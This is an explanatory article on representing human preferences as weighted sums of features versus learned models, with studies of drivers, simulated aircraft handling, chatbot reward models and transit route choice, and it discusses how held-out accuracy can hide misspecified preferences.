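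In the published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), Plonsky and colleagues report that the winning model also outperformed deep learning on large datasets. Well-chosen features from behavioural theory therefore improved predictions even with plentiful data and an algorithm that could, in principle, have discovered them.

Evidence from games suggests a larger gap in predictive accuracy. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (Enke, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. A neural network predicted these decisions more accurately than the leading theories did, and the researchers then modified it into an interpretable model.

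### Learning the features and keeping the sum

A compromise is to keep the reward as a weighted sum but learn some of the features. Katz and colleagues did this for 15 licensed drivers, who compared simulated car trajectories. The researchers supplied four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding the other car. For each driver, they trained a small neural network on 70 answers to learn a fifth feature and used another 30 answers to choose among networks.

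On 75 new comparisons, the extra feature raised accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The remaining driver already had the highest accuracy with the four original features. A 2% gain is only one or two comparisons and could be luck, but luck is a hard way to explain gains for 14 of 15 drivers. The best trajectories for almost all the drivers were nearly identical with the original features alone, but varied from driver to driver with the learned feature.

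However, adding a learned feature makes the weights harder to interpret. One driver's learned feature rewarded driving straight, staying on the road and keeping to the left of the other car. It overlapped with the engineers' features, so the weight on "heading straight" no longer measured how much that driver cared about heading. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right and the weight on heading cancelled this out. The network also couldn't learn whether drivers preferred to be ahead or behind, because its inputs included the distance between the cars but not which was in front. When the researchers supplied that information for one driver, they found that the driver preferred to be ahead.

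A decision tree is easier to read. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses a tree that sorts each moment of a simulated flight by yes-or-no rules, such as whether the aircraft is below a certain altitude, and assigns one reward to each final category, or leaf. A tree for bus trips might give −0.10 to each minute of riding, −0.15 to each of the first ten minutes of waiting and −0.40 to each later one. A trip with 12 minutes of riding and 20 of waiting would then score −1.2 − 1.5 − 4.0 = −6.7. This is still a weighted sum, with the minutes spent in each leaf as its features, but the program has chosen the cut-offs.

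Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three flying tasks. For each task, they used formulas rather than pilots to generate 1,000 comparisons, then trained a simulated pilot on each learned reward. On a scale where 0 means flying as well as a pilot trained on the true formula and 1 means flying at random, the median scores were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for trees and 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for networks. The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to check.

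The trees did worst on the task whose true reward was a weighted sum, probably because a tree can only approximate a linear function in steps. The comparison didn't include a linear model, so it can't show whether the trees improved on one. On two of the tasks, the trees matched the direction of the recorded preferences better than the networks did, but the pilots trained on the trees flew worse.

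### From hand-chosen features to chatbots

Nobody has a short list of measurable features that captures what makes a chatbot's answer good. Bewley and colleagues describe the field's move from linear rewards to deep neural networks, which followed the approach of Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network on people's comparisons instead of weighting hand-chosen features. In a typical reward model for a chatbot, a language model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, and the final layer still takes a weighted sum of them. These numbers serve as the features, but they don't have names as hand-chosen features do.

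In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested whether such a model can recover a simple weighted sum. They took chatbot answers with existing scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preferences from a reward of ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following. They trained the reward model on the text and the preferences, but not the scores. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the model on similar answers and on answers whose two scores were negatively correlated.

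| Correlation between the scores in training | Accuracy on similar answers | Accuracy when the scores conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar answers barely changes down the table, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the problem. When the scores conflict, even the model trained on unrelated scores loses about five points, probably in part because those comparisons are closer. The rest of the loss comes from the training data. If truthful answers usually also follow instructions, the data provide little evidence about whether people care about truthfulness or instruction-following. In the full dataset, the correlation between the two is 0.63.

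In their second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed two groups of simulated raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group had rated only its own type of question, all three model designs had an accuracy below 55% on the other group's questions, not much better than guessing. Accuracy rose when the training data included some ratings of the other type of question, and rose further when the model learned one set of features for everyone and a separate scoring layer for each group.

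In 2025 and 2026, developers also returned to explicit sums in chatbot training, using weighted lists of written criteria. A list for medical questions might give 5 points for telling the user when to see a doctor and 3 for plain language, and subtract 8 for a wrong dose. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets and the points are summed. Developers can read and argue about such a list, but adding up the points again assumes that features don't interact. Plain language should earn nothing if it makes a wrong dose more convincing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a milder example: the ideal length is shorter for a summary than for a story, so no single weight on conciseness suits both.

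### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

A weighted sum can predict people's judgements without describing how they think. Dawes recounts that in 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models *paramorphic*, meaning that they simulate an expert's judgements without implying that the expert computes a weighted sum.

The ellipses show why predictive accuracy can't settle the question. Over the usual range, someone who valued them by the hidden formula would choose almost exactly like someone who added the three scores. But an ellipse with scores of 3, 3 and 3 and one with scores of 9, 0 and 0 both have a sum of 9, though their true values are 27 and zero. Testing on more held-out ellipses from the usual range would not reveal this difference. Forecasting choices about something new, as McFadden's team did for BART, is a harder test than predicting more choices of the kind already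 recorded.

More accurate models can be worse at predicting the effects of a change. Oon and colleagues checked how each model's predictions changed when they altered a route's features. Four of the more flexible models predicted that more walking would make a route more attractive to passengers, up to about 15 minutes. One of these was the model with squares, products and fixed main weights. It could still make this prediction because fixing the weight on walking doesn't fix the terms that multiply walking by itself or by the fare.

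The researchers suggest that people prefer trains and walk further to reach them than to reach buses. If so, the networks had correctly learned that passengers choose routes with longer walks, but a planner who moved the station entrances further away would still lose passengers. The plain weighted sum was less accurate on held-out journeys but correctly penalised walking, although the penalty is probably too small for the same reason.
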